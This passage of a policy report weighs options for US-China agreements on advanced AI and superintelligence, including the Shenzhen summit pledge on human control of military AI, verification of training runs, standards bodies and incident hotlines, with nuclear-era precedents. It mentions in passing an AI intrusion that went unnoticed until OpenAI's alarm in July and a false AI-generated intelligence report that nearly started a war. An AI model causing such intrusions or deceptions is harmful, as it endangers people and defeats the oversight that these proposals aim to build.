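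Some members of Congress want to go much further. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a ban on self-improving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that his fellow Democrat Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but he told the summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it".

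### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks agreed on in May began in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi visited the White House that week, the US side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

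On 10 November Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Press reports to the end of the month describe no separate session of officials, so the exchange took place only if the summit itself counts as one.

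Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge extends a 2024 agreement between the two countries to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also still have to decide which operations count as major.

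The pledge may require the armed forces to change very little, because an officer who approves each AI recommendation within seconds would satisfy the wording Bessent described. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments set clear limits.

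Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer, since he did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would start. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must always stay under human control.

Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected. The economist Cui Fan told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Moscow had drawn a similar conclusion about Baruch's offer. Bessent, giving the American view on CNBC, called US companies' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in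 Miami.

### Choosing a kind of agreement

The table sets out the main routes that people have proposed.

| Route | Closest precedent | What the leading powers would give up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The goal itself | Nobody can tell from outside when a project is close |
| Inspected limit on training | SALT and its successors | Larger training runs and some secrecy | The checks are unfinished, and algorithms improve |
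| International monopoly | Baruch Plan | Their national projects | Somebody has to go first |
| Standards body | International Civil Aviation Organization | The freedom to release untested products | Little hold over countries with large markets of their own |
| Confidence-building measures | Hotline of 1963 | Some secrecy about accidents | They restrain nobody |
| Domestic rules first | US atomic energy law of 1946 | Their companies' freedom | Rivals remain unbound |

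Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should impose an outright ban now instead of waiting for another warning. A ban is easy to explain, and it could help build the kind of norm that Robichaud credits with limiting the bomb. But the Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme.

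A ban on superintelligence therefore needs checks, and inspectors can't look for superintelligence directly. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on checking chips and training runs instead, and it sets out a staged path to the full agreement. Stages reduce the problem that defeated the Baruch and Gromyko plans, because each government can concede a little and check the response before it concedes more. Staging works only if, at every stage, either side could withdraw without leaving the other much worse off. A first stage that counted chips might meet this condition, since neither side would have lost any computing power if the count stopped. A first stage that halted training would favour whichever side had the better model when training stopped.

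The Oxford study describes a non-proliferation regime as a possible foundation for AI governance but concludes that it would probably work less well than it has for nuclear weapons. Verified limits would address more of the dangers than non-proliferation would, but the study suggests that some obstacles to checking them may have no technical solution. It also considers an international monopoly on advanced AI, a single joint project that would end the race if it included every country able to run its own. The United States and China would have to merge their best companies' work, a larger concession than the one Stalin refused.

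*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a standards body that would certify countries instead of individual companies. Members could refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation already works in a similar way. American officials check whether a foreign country's aviation regulator meets international standards, and if it does not, they block that country's airlines from adding routes to the United States.

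This would put real pressure on a middle-sized country that wanted to host a careless developer, but much less on the United States or China, which have large markets of their own and could in effect certify themselves by staying out. The body could still be useful to them, because agreed test methods would make any later limit easier to define. Roytburg points out that extensive testing would burden smaller companies, since only a few rich developers could easily afford it.

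Confidence-building measures require the least of rivals. They are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread one another. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) places the September agreements in this category because they contain no enforcement and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. An earlier example is the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, which they used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 2016 Barack Obama used the same kind of channel to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

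Such measures are easy to drop, and Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one of them in 2023. But they address a danger that already exists. The article mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran.

An incident channel can carry only what the sender knows and is willing to admit. In the weeks before OpenAI's own alarm went off in July, a government relying on the company could not have warned anyone. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. Other countries can measure radiation that crosses their borders, but the victims of an AI intrusion may never notice it. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents within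 five months of Chernobyl, which shows that they can agree quickly on a narrow duty after a scare.

Dario Amodei proposed at the Security Council in September that countries begin with promises all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check that others were keeping their commitments, and later build a global alert system. The first step is easy because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids these weapons, so it would not show whether countries are willing to accept new limits.

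Setting up the alert system first would make more sense, since Washington and Beijing have already agreed to a channel and the system needs no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a hotline, and they took nine more years to agree on their first missile limits. If Jack Clark's estimate is right, AI may be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, long before another nine-year process could finish.
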